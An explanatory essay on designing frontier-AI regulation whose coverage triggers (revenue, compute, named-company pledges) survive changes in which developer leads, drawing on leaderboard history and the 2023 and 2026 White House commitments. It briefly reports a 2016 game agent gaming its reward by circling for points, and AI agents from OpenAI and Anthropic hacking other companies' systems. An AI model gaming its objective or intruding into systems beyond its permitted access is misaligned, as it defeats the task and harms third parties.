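# Designing AI regulation that works regardless of which developer ends up leading

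## What it means for a rule to depend on who leads

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence mostly target the few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators usually define whom a rule covers by criteria that fit the current leaders, such as a certain amount of revenue or computing. But the leaders change, and drafters don't know who will lead next. The design problem is to write a rule that still covers the right developers when a different company leads.

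Suppose a law places safety duties on every AI company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell then trains a model as capable as any in the world. The law doesn't cover the laboratory because it has no revenue, but it does cover a competitor that has a weaker model and earns more than $500 million a year from a popular chatbot.

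Laboratories of roughly this kind exist. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after almost a decade at OpenAI. In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue or product, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, which the laboratory said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). It had raised $7 billion in total by late August, according to Globes (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). Whether or not its models turn out to be the best, a company can have the means to reach the frontier and still fall below any revenue threshold.

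Actual statutes are usually more careful than the imaginary one. Most duties in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Some others, including transparency reports and whistleblower protections, apply to any company above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue. The laboratory with nothing to sell would therefore have only some of its rivals' duties. It would also fall outside the upper tiers of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, because those tiers count AI spending but still require a minimum revenue.

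### Ways to say whom a rule covers

A law's trigger is the test that determines whether the law covers a developer or model. Drafters can choose from six main kinds.

- A list of names: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, an episode that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recount, and a company that did not sign promised nothing.
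- A property of the company, or entity-based trigger: SB 53's $500 million revenue line is an example.
- A property of the model, or model-based trigger: Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, attached reporting requirements to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A use: Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, which applies to that activity whichever company built the underlying model.
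- A harm: tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, reaches whoever wrongfully caused the injury.
- Control of a shared input: since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, a burden that falls on the seller of the chips.

The last kind is ecosystem-level rules. They concern something all developers share or affect, such as chips, cloud services, reported incidents or public defences, and they apply whichever developer leads.

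A law about a use, a harm or a shared input need not describe the leading developer, but such laws have drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that use-based rules can burden model development as heavily as model-based ones, and often more heavily, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting the models. Rules on inputs are blunt. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, observe that companies further down the supply chain know more about how people use AI, whereas a restriction near the chip factory has to work without that knowledge. For example, the same computing capacity can produce phishing emails and ordinary marketing copy, so restricting it affects both.

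Most triggers are automatic, so a company's duties begin when it crosses a threshold. Some laws add designation, an official decision that brings a particular company or model under the rule. Designation can cover a developer that the automatic triggers miss, if an official notices the developer and acts in time.

### Trigger and duty

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish between whom a rule covers and what it requires of them. A good deal of confusion about "regulating models" or "regulating companies" comes from conflating the two.

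A model-based trigger can carry company-wide duties. Under SB 53, training a single model above 10^26 operations gives the developer's employees whistleblower protections, which have nothing to do with that model's properties. Conversely, the FRONTIER Act identifies "large" developers by revenue and spending, then requires each to publish a safety framework covering all its frontier models (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

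The two parts can also fail separately. If the trigger fails, the new leader has no obligations under the rule, and if the duty fails, the right company spends its effort on the wrong thing. For example, a duty to test each finished model before sale does little about dangerous behaviour that emerges during training, or about a developer that keeps its best model for internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples of risks that are not tied to a particular model, such as the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders. Even a perfect trigger would not address these risks unless the duties covered the company's conduct as a whole.

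### Licensing, compute reporting and liability

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority approves, so the regulator must know beforehand who must apply, which tests the model must take, and what result is good enough. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government review can also happen by request. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" in 2026 because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The advantage of prior approval is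 clearest where a harm is fast or irreversible. But it also requires the regulator to predict harms from a technology with very many uses, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that preventive rules may be too broad as a result.

Compute reporting requires less of the government, which need not approve anything. A developer tells a public office that it is training, or has trained, a model above a set amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often called FLOP. The threshold and the method of counting must be set in advance. Developers can estimate the total before a training run begins, so they know early whether they will have to report. The reports could also cover training data and architecture, results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and security practices, all of which Toner and Fist list in their summary of a series of expert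 workshops on frontier regulation. They judged this kind of reporting ready to implement at a time when licensing was not, since regulators lacked expertise and the field lacked settled ways of managing risk. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) includes registration of frontier models in the legal infrastructure that governments need in order to generate rules.

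Under liability, the injured person sues after the harm, and a court decides who pays. This requires no list of companies or technical threshold beforehand, but it does require evidence afterwards, chiefly of what caused the injury, and a defendant who can pay. The prospect of a lawsuit is less of a deterrent to a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court might award. Curl and Rozenshtein class liability as partly preventive, because companies take care to avoid being sued, but they point out that the losses fall first on victims, who then face a slow and uncertain legal process. People who cannot afford lawyers may never recover anything.

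### When the proxy stops tracking the purpose

A rule is under-inclusive if it misses developers its drafters meant to cover, and over-inclusive if it covers developers they did not. The revenue law in the opening example is both, since it misses the laboratory with the dangerous model and burdens the company with the harmless chatbot.

Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is normal. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it far more easily than an instruction to "drive safely". Speed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for safety. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails. The term comes from technical AI research. In 2016, OpenAI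 researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The agent learned to score higher by driving in circles and collecting power-ups, and it never finished the race.

Laws go wrong in a similar way, usually because the technology changes. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home copying of music, assuming that digital audio tape recorders would soon be everywhere. Its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. Less than six years later, record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, which copied files from hard drives, and the court held that the Act did not cover the device.

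The closest precedent for AI thresholds is probably the American export control on supercomputers. The government wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines soon passed that threshold. Officials raised it to 1,500 million in 1994 and kept raising it, three times in 2000 alone, until it reached 85,000 million, more than four hundred times the original. By the late 1990s, anyone with enough ordinary computers could link them into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have served the purpose, but the control stayed in force until 2006.

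Training compute has the same problem. As computing gets cheaper, more unremarkable models exceed a fixed threshold. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so dangerous models can fall below it. Both trends helped cut the price of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The Institute's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that nested proxies are particularly prone to drift from their purpose. Koessler and colleagues accordingly recommend using compute only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

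Companies may deliberately make a proxy less accurate. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. A developer that would face heavy duties above a compute threshold has a similar reason to count its compute in a way that keeps the total below the threshold.

Drafters can choose whether to risk covering too many models or too few. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that year, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* expected to perform as well as those models, which guarded against covering too few. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which guarded against covering too many as compute grew cheaper. A threshold also doesn't necessarily reflect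 anyone's estimate of danger. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 lists raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made in response to opponents.

Regulators can revise a proxy. After the 2022 chip controls, Nvidia sold modified chips in China that complied with the wording. The Commerce Department banned those too in October 2023, a year after the original rule. The new rule took effect within a week of its announcement, but federal agencies ordinarily have to invite comments and then wait 30 days after publication. A number written into a statute stays there until the legislature votes to change it.

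### Five ways the lead can move

A proxy for "the leading developers" can stop identifying them in several ways, and a rule that works under one of these shifts may fail under another. The table lists five shifts and what a rule needs in order to handle each.

| Shift | What happens | What passing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Change of order among known leaders | A company already near the front overtakes the rest | The new leader owes at least what the old one owed, with no amendment or fresh signature |
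| New entrant | A company with little history or revenue trains a frontier model | Duties begin before the model can do harm |
| Cheaper method | A developer reaches the frontier with much less compute or money | Coverage does not hinge on the amount used or spent |
| Foreign or open-weight leader | The best model comes from abroad, or anyone can download it | Someone within the law's reach owes a duty that still reduces the risk |
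| Failure or absorption of a leader | A leader goes bankrupt, or another company buys it | Someone remains answerable for its models and for the harm they cause |

Timing is part of the reason a rule can miss a new entrant. SB 53 uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, so a company that started selling in January and earned a billion dollars by December would not count as a "large" developer until the following year.

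Critics of compute thresholds worry most about a shift to cheaper methods. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that ever-larger training runs made AI development easy to monitor, because companies needed scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track. Other ways of gaining capability are harder to track. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can also pass on capabilities at much lower cost.

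Foreign and open-weight leaders share a row because both put the model beyond the reach of the developer-focused rule, but for different reasons. A foreign developer may have no office, staff or assets for a regulator to act against. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may come from a law-abiding domestic company that can no longer recall it. Absorption by a larger company can extend a rule's reach. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a laboratory with no sales could cross the revenue threshold on the day a large company bought it. Bankruptcy tends to shrink a rule's reach, especially for liability, because a failed company has little left to pay with.

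A law that covered every model ever trained would cope with most of these shifts, but it would cover far too many developers, so an assessment of a rule should also consider the developers it covers by mistake. Which developers those are depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish models at or beyond the current state of the art from models above a fixed level of risk. A company that falls behind should drop out of a rule meant to watch for unknown risks, but it should stay in a rule meant to contain a fixed danger, because being overtaken doesn't make its model safer.

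## How often the leading developer has changed, and who foresaw it

Writing a rule around the current leader is risky only if the lead changes often or passes to companies the drafters did not expect. On one widely used index, the top-ranked developer has changed about a dozen times since early 2023, but only among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many other companies have in turn held the places just behind them.

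### First place since 2023

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Because some benchmarks are much harder than others, Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together from all the results. An AI model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The method dates from 2025, so all earlier leads were calculated in retrospect, and officials drafting rules in 2023 could not have consulted them.

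Evidence for 2022 is limited. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. It treats GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first frontier model in its standard data. The table starts with GPT-4 and lists the releases that moved first place from one company to another, using data as of 1 September 2026.

| Date | New leader | Model | Days the company led |
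|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
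| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | still leading on 1 September |

The leading developer changed nine times in a little over three years. But OpenAI led on 1,020 of the 1,183 days (86%) between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and Google's two leads lasted 39 days in total.

The top model changes more often than the leading company. GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of top model since February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. The September data also contain 17 changes, but in eight of them OpenAI overtook its own earlier model, which would not have affected a rule that named companies. The median company in the table held its lead for twelve weeks.

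OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in September 2026. By late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied it at 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. This brings the total to eleven changes of lead. Globaia, a website that charts the index, counts twelve. A difference of one isn't surprising, because Epoch refits every score when it adds models or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points.

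Such revisions can change the leader after the fact. In the data that Epoch AI published in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. By September the scores had been revised to 161.71 and 162.48, which meant that Anthropic had been ahead since June. Both gaps are tiny compared with the uncertainty, since the 90% interval for each model is about six points wide. A law that placed extra duties on the top-ranked company would have had to specify which version of the data counted, and a difference of less than one point would have determined which company had those duties.

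### Other measures of the lead

Which developer leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by subject. When Astra took first place overall, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, it also set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A regulator worried about automated hacking might care more about the software engineering result than the mathematics one.

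Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index, had Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra in late October, when the two were tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Sometimes the choice of test makes a larger difference. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore scored about twice as high as the other two on this test, but on the Capabilities Index it was only five points above their October score.

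A fourth company, Elon Musk's xAI, has led at least one public leaderboard, though never the Capabilities Index. LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare anonymous answers, and in October 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shared first place. xAI's Grok 4.1 took the top spot the next month. *The November Revolution* (Zero Shot Press, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 displaced it in less than a day.

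All these rankings omit models that companies have not released, or date them late. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before the public had access to it (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On a version of the index limited to cybersecurity, Mythos Preview scored 165, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, scored 162. A ranking based only on models on general sale would therefore have shown the wrong company leading in cybersecurity, where the risk was most immediate.

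### The companies just behind

A list of regulated companies would normally include more than the leader, so changes in the leading group would affect it more than changes in first place. The next table ranks companies by the best model each had released by a given date, again using the scores of 1 September 2026.

| Date | Top five companies, best first | New to the five |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, 01.AI, Google | |
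| End of 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft | DeepSeek, Microsoft |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | xAI |
| Mid-August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba | Moonshot, Alibaba |

The table includes seven companies besides the three that have led. A list of the top five at the end of 2023 would have included Mistral, a French startup whose best model was about 20 points behind the leader by August 2026. It would have left out Microsoft and four of the companies that later entered the group. Between these dates, Meta was also second for two weeks in the summer of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek was second for five weeks in early 2025, and xAI was second from July to September 2025. Between February and July 2026, fourth place went from xAI to Meta, then to Alibaba, back to xAI for one day, and to Meta again.

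Some of this movement is noise, since less than half a point separated fifth place from sixth in every row of the table. The index may also overrate some newcomers. Epoch AI notes evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, so the gap to the leaders may be larger than it looks. Artificial Analysis's October revision of its rival index supports this. It replaced several tests, so that 60% of the index now rests on private questions or answers, and the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot's third place, which came from its Kimi K3 model, may therefore overstate how close it was to the leaders.

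The size of the lead also matters. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven points is roughly half a year of progress. At the end of 2024, no other company was within seven points of OpenAI. A year later, Google and Anthropic were. By mid-August 2026, Anthropic had taken the lead, and five companies were within seven points of it. Fewer companies were probably that close by October, when Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on Artificial Analysis's index, with Google next.

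The leading developer on the Capabilities Index has always been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Foreign companies are still near the front, with at least one Chinese company in every row of the table.

All this makes the case for company-based rules stronger than it looks from the number of changes in first place. A rule that named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the end of 2024 would have covered every company that has led the index since. A short list would have worked well for monitoring the most advanced systems for unknown dangers.

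The same list would have done badly if the purpose were to contain a particular level of capability. GPT-5 was the only model to score 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. A year later, nine other companies had a model that scored at least as high: Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Thinking Machines. If GPT-5 had been just capable enough to seriously help an attacker, a rule limited to the three leading companies would have missed seven of the ten developers with such a model.

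### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of leaders

The best-documented forecasting track records are for how fast AI will improve, which is a different question from who will lead. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

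None of these results shows whether anyone foresaw which developer would lead, because a forecaster could have predicted the FrontierMath score exactly and still named the wrong company.

The same goes for trend lines. Epoch AI fitted one to record-setting models up to June 2026. Extended to late October, it gives about 167 points, when the two best models scored 169. For mid-November it gives 168, with a 90% interval that ends just above 174, about what Fable 5.2 scored. Traders on the prediction market Manifold have also bet on the year's highest score, in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In the spring of 2026 they thought 170 to 175 the most likely range, at 28%. The question resolves on 31 December. Both forecasts look reasonable so far, and they would look equally reasonable if Google had set the record.

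Forecasts that name a company are harder to score. On 10 November 2026, Musk conceded that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported that month. The deadline falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027, so the prediction is still open. It could come true without putting xAI in the lead, because Anthropic had published results for the stronger Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Musk also has an obvious interest in the outcome, and a drafter should give little weight to any executive's forecast of this kind about their own company.

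In *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (March 2025), Kannegieter argued that frontier models might become a commodity, with rivals matching one another's advances too quickly for any company to keep a lasting advantage. Even smaller firms might keep up without the leaders' resources. This would make regulation harder, because voluntary standards depend on coordination among producers, which becomes more difficult with each additional producer. Kannegieter presented this as a possibility and gave no date, so it can't be marked right or wrong. Nine companies matched GPT-5 within about a year, which fits the argument, but first place stayed among three companies, and the best open-weight model still trailed by 12 points in October.

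Microsoft's case shows the risk of reading too much into a single announcement. Kannegieter cited as mounting evidence that the company had just announced in-house models it said rivalled OpenAI's. Microsoft was fifth on the index at the end of 2024, but the September 2026 data contain no Microsoft model released after 2024.

Without a long series of scored forecasts about leaders, a simple baseline is to predict that the company now leading the index will also be leading a year later. Made on the first day of every month from April 2023 to August 2025, that prediction would have been right 16 times out of 29, or 55%. Always answering "OpenAI" would have been right 21 times, and always answering "OpenAI, Anthropic or Google" would have been right every time.

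The perfect score partly reflects hindsight, however. At the end of 2023 Google ranked fifth, behind Mistral and 01.AI, and only a fraction of a point ahead of Stability AI. Someone choosing three names from the scores alone would have picked Mistral instead of Google. A drafter who also considered Google's advantages in money, chips and research staff, which a benchmark ranking leaves out, might well have chosen correctly.

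Prediction markets also take bets on which company will have the best model at the end of a given month or year. Even accurate odds would be of limited use to a legislature, since a statute usually has to work for much longer than that.

### How long a list stays complete

Let *p* be the chance that at least one newcomer joins the leading group in a given year. If *p* is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance that a fixed list of leading developers remains complete for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

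| Assumed yearly chance of a newcomer | Still complete after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 6.6 years |
| *p* = 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 1.9 years |

Both values of *p* are assumptions, chosen to show how sensitive the result is to *p*. At the lower value, a list would probably stay complete for longer than a legislature's term, but at the higher value it would more likely than not be incomplete within two years.

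Which assumption fits the record better depends on the size of the leading group. For the top five, both assumptions are too low. At least one newcomer joined in each of the three periods between the dates in the table, although the last period lasted less than eight months. The chance of newcomers in three years running would be under 3% if *p* were 0.3, and 0.1% if *p* were 0.1. The narrow margins around fifth place inflate the number of newcomers, but xAI and DeepSeek each reached second place at some point, so they were more than statistical accidents.

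The set of companies that have held first place has changed much less often. A list containing only OpenAI would have become incomplete less than a year after GPT-4's release, when Anthropic took the lead. With Anthropic added, the list would have stayed complete for another 13 months, until Google first led in March 2025. No other company has led the index in the 20 months since. This is only weak evidence that the group has settled, because a gap that long would have an 84% probability if *p* were 0.1, and 55% even if *p* were 0.3.

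The formula gives every omission equal weight, so missing a company that ranks fifth for a week counts as much as missing the leader for a year. It also doesn't account for companies that fall behind. Mistral would have stayed on a list from 2023 and kept its duties, which is too broad if the list is meant for the most advanced developers. Regular revision would help with both problems. If an official updated the list every January, it would only have to withstand one year of turnover, so the probability that it was still complete in December would be 90% under the first assumption and 70% under the second, however old the statute was.

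## Pledges signed by named companies, 2023 and 2026

A list of names is the simplest trigger, because a company is either on it or not. The White House has produced two such lists for advanced AI, one under President Biden in July 2023 and one under President Trump in September 2026. Joining was voluntary. Both lists include all three developers that have led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but five of the ten developers that had a model at least as capable as GPT-5 by August 2026 are on neither list.

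### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, to let outsiders report vulnerabilities, to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

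Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then available, so the pledge did not cover every model a signatory had.

The seven companies have since fared very differently.

| Signatory in 2023 | Since then | Signed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Led the index for most of the period | Yes |
| Anthropic | Led the index in November 2026 | Yes |
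| Google | Led the index twice, briefly | Yes |
| Meta | Briefly second in 2024, and later matched GPT-5 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Fifth at the end of 2024, with no newer model in the index data | No |
| Amazon | Outside the top five at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | No |
| Inflection | Lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 | No |

Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a month before it signed the pledge. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft also paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models. Inflection stayed in business and switched to selling AI tools to companies. It remained a signatory, but most of the people who would have carried out its promises had left. Microsoft had signed the same pledge, but if a company that hadn't signed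 had hired the team, the pledge would no longer have covered the team's work.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the 2023 list that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. None of these nine later signatories has ever led the index. The most important company that never joined was xAI, which Elon Musk had announced nine days before the original seven signed. By the summer of 2025, xAI had the second-best model in the world.

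### The accord of September 2026

Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with representatives of six companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

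The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
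3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The main safety promise of 2023 was to test each new model before release. The 2026 accord's duties concern how the whole company operates, so they also cover models kept for internal use. Like the 2023 pledge, though, the accord applies only to the companies that signed it.

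The accord created no legal requirements and had no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

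David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

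### The deadline for hiring auditors

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its officials met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

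The deadlines apply only to the six companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes them as dates the companies agreed to and mentions no one else. The deadlines are also not legally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) says that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no date by which an auditor must finish. A signatory could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything. By contrast, an Illinois law passed in 2026 requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, whether or not they have signed a pledge (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

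### Who is on the lists and who is missing

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed in both July 2023 and September 2026. Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft signed only the first pledge, while Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026 but not in July 2023. Nvidia was among the companies that joined the 2023 pledge later. If those companies are counted, xAI is the only new signatory, and eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories did not sign in 2026.

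Most of those eleven do not build frontier models, so their absence matters little. Microsoft and Amazon matter more, because both have the money and computing power to return to the frontier. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but that neither company signed. A reader of a voluntary list can't tell whether a company is missing because it is unimportant or because it was unwilling to sign.

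The five developers that had matched GPT-5 by August 2026 and signed neither pledge are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines. The first four are Chinese, and Thinking Machines is an American company that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded in 2025. Safe Superintelligence also signed neither pledge, although Nvidia, one of its investors, signed both.

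### Both pledges under the five shifts

The pledges still cover the leading company when the lead passes from one signatory to another. Every company that has led the index since GPT-4 signed both pledges, so when Anthropic overtook OpenAI, it had already made the same promises. A law that named only the top company would have needed an amendment each time the lead changed.

The pledges' main weakness is that they leave out new entrants. The 2023 pledge did not include xAI, which made no safety promise to the White House until more than three years later. The 2026 accord does not include Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence, so it does not require either company to tell the government anything, however good their next models are.

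Pledges signed by named companies work better than compute thresholds when someone finds a way to train models with less compute, but only for companies that have already signed. If Google trained a frontier model with a hundredth of the usual compute, its promises would still apply. However, more efficient methods also let more companies reach the frontier, and those companies are the least likely to have signed. DeepSeek reached second place in early 2025 without being on the White House list.

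Neither pledge would work well if a foreign developer took the lead. Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI signed the 2023 pledge, but no Chinese developer has signed either one. Both pledges also do little about open-weight models, because even a signatory such as Meta can't recall them after release.

Pledges have had mixed results when a leading developer failed or was absorbed. Inflection's promises became nearly meaningless when its staff left. The transition was smoother for xAI, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. Musk signed for xAI in September, and in December the White House listed SpaceX as the signatory. But Musk runs both companies. A buyer that had never signed would not have taken on the seller's promises, and a bankrupt signatory would have no one left to keep them.

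### The case for names

The best argument for a pledge signed by named companies is that it can be agreed quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft before the lunch, Huang helped gather support, and the companies signed within about a week of the first conversation. California took more than a year and a half to go from the introduction of SB 1047 to the enactment of SB 53. If models are already hacking into other companies' systems, an incomplete list of signatories this week may prevent more harm than a complete one in two years.

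A list of named companies also means that drafters don't have to decide how many operations or dollars make a developer dangerous, and a company can't get off the list by counting its compute differently. It avoids over-inclusion very well, since small companies with harmless models don't have to hire lawyers to find out whether they are covered.

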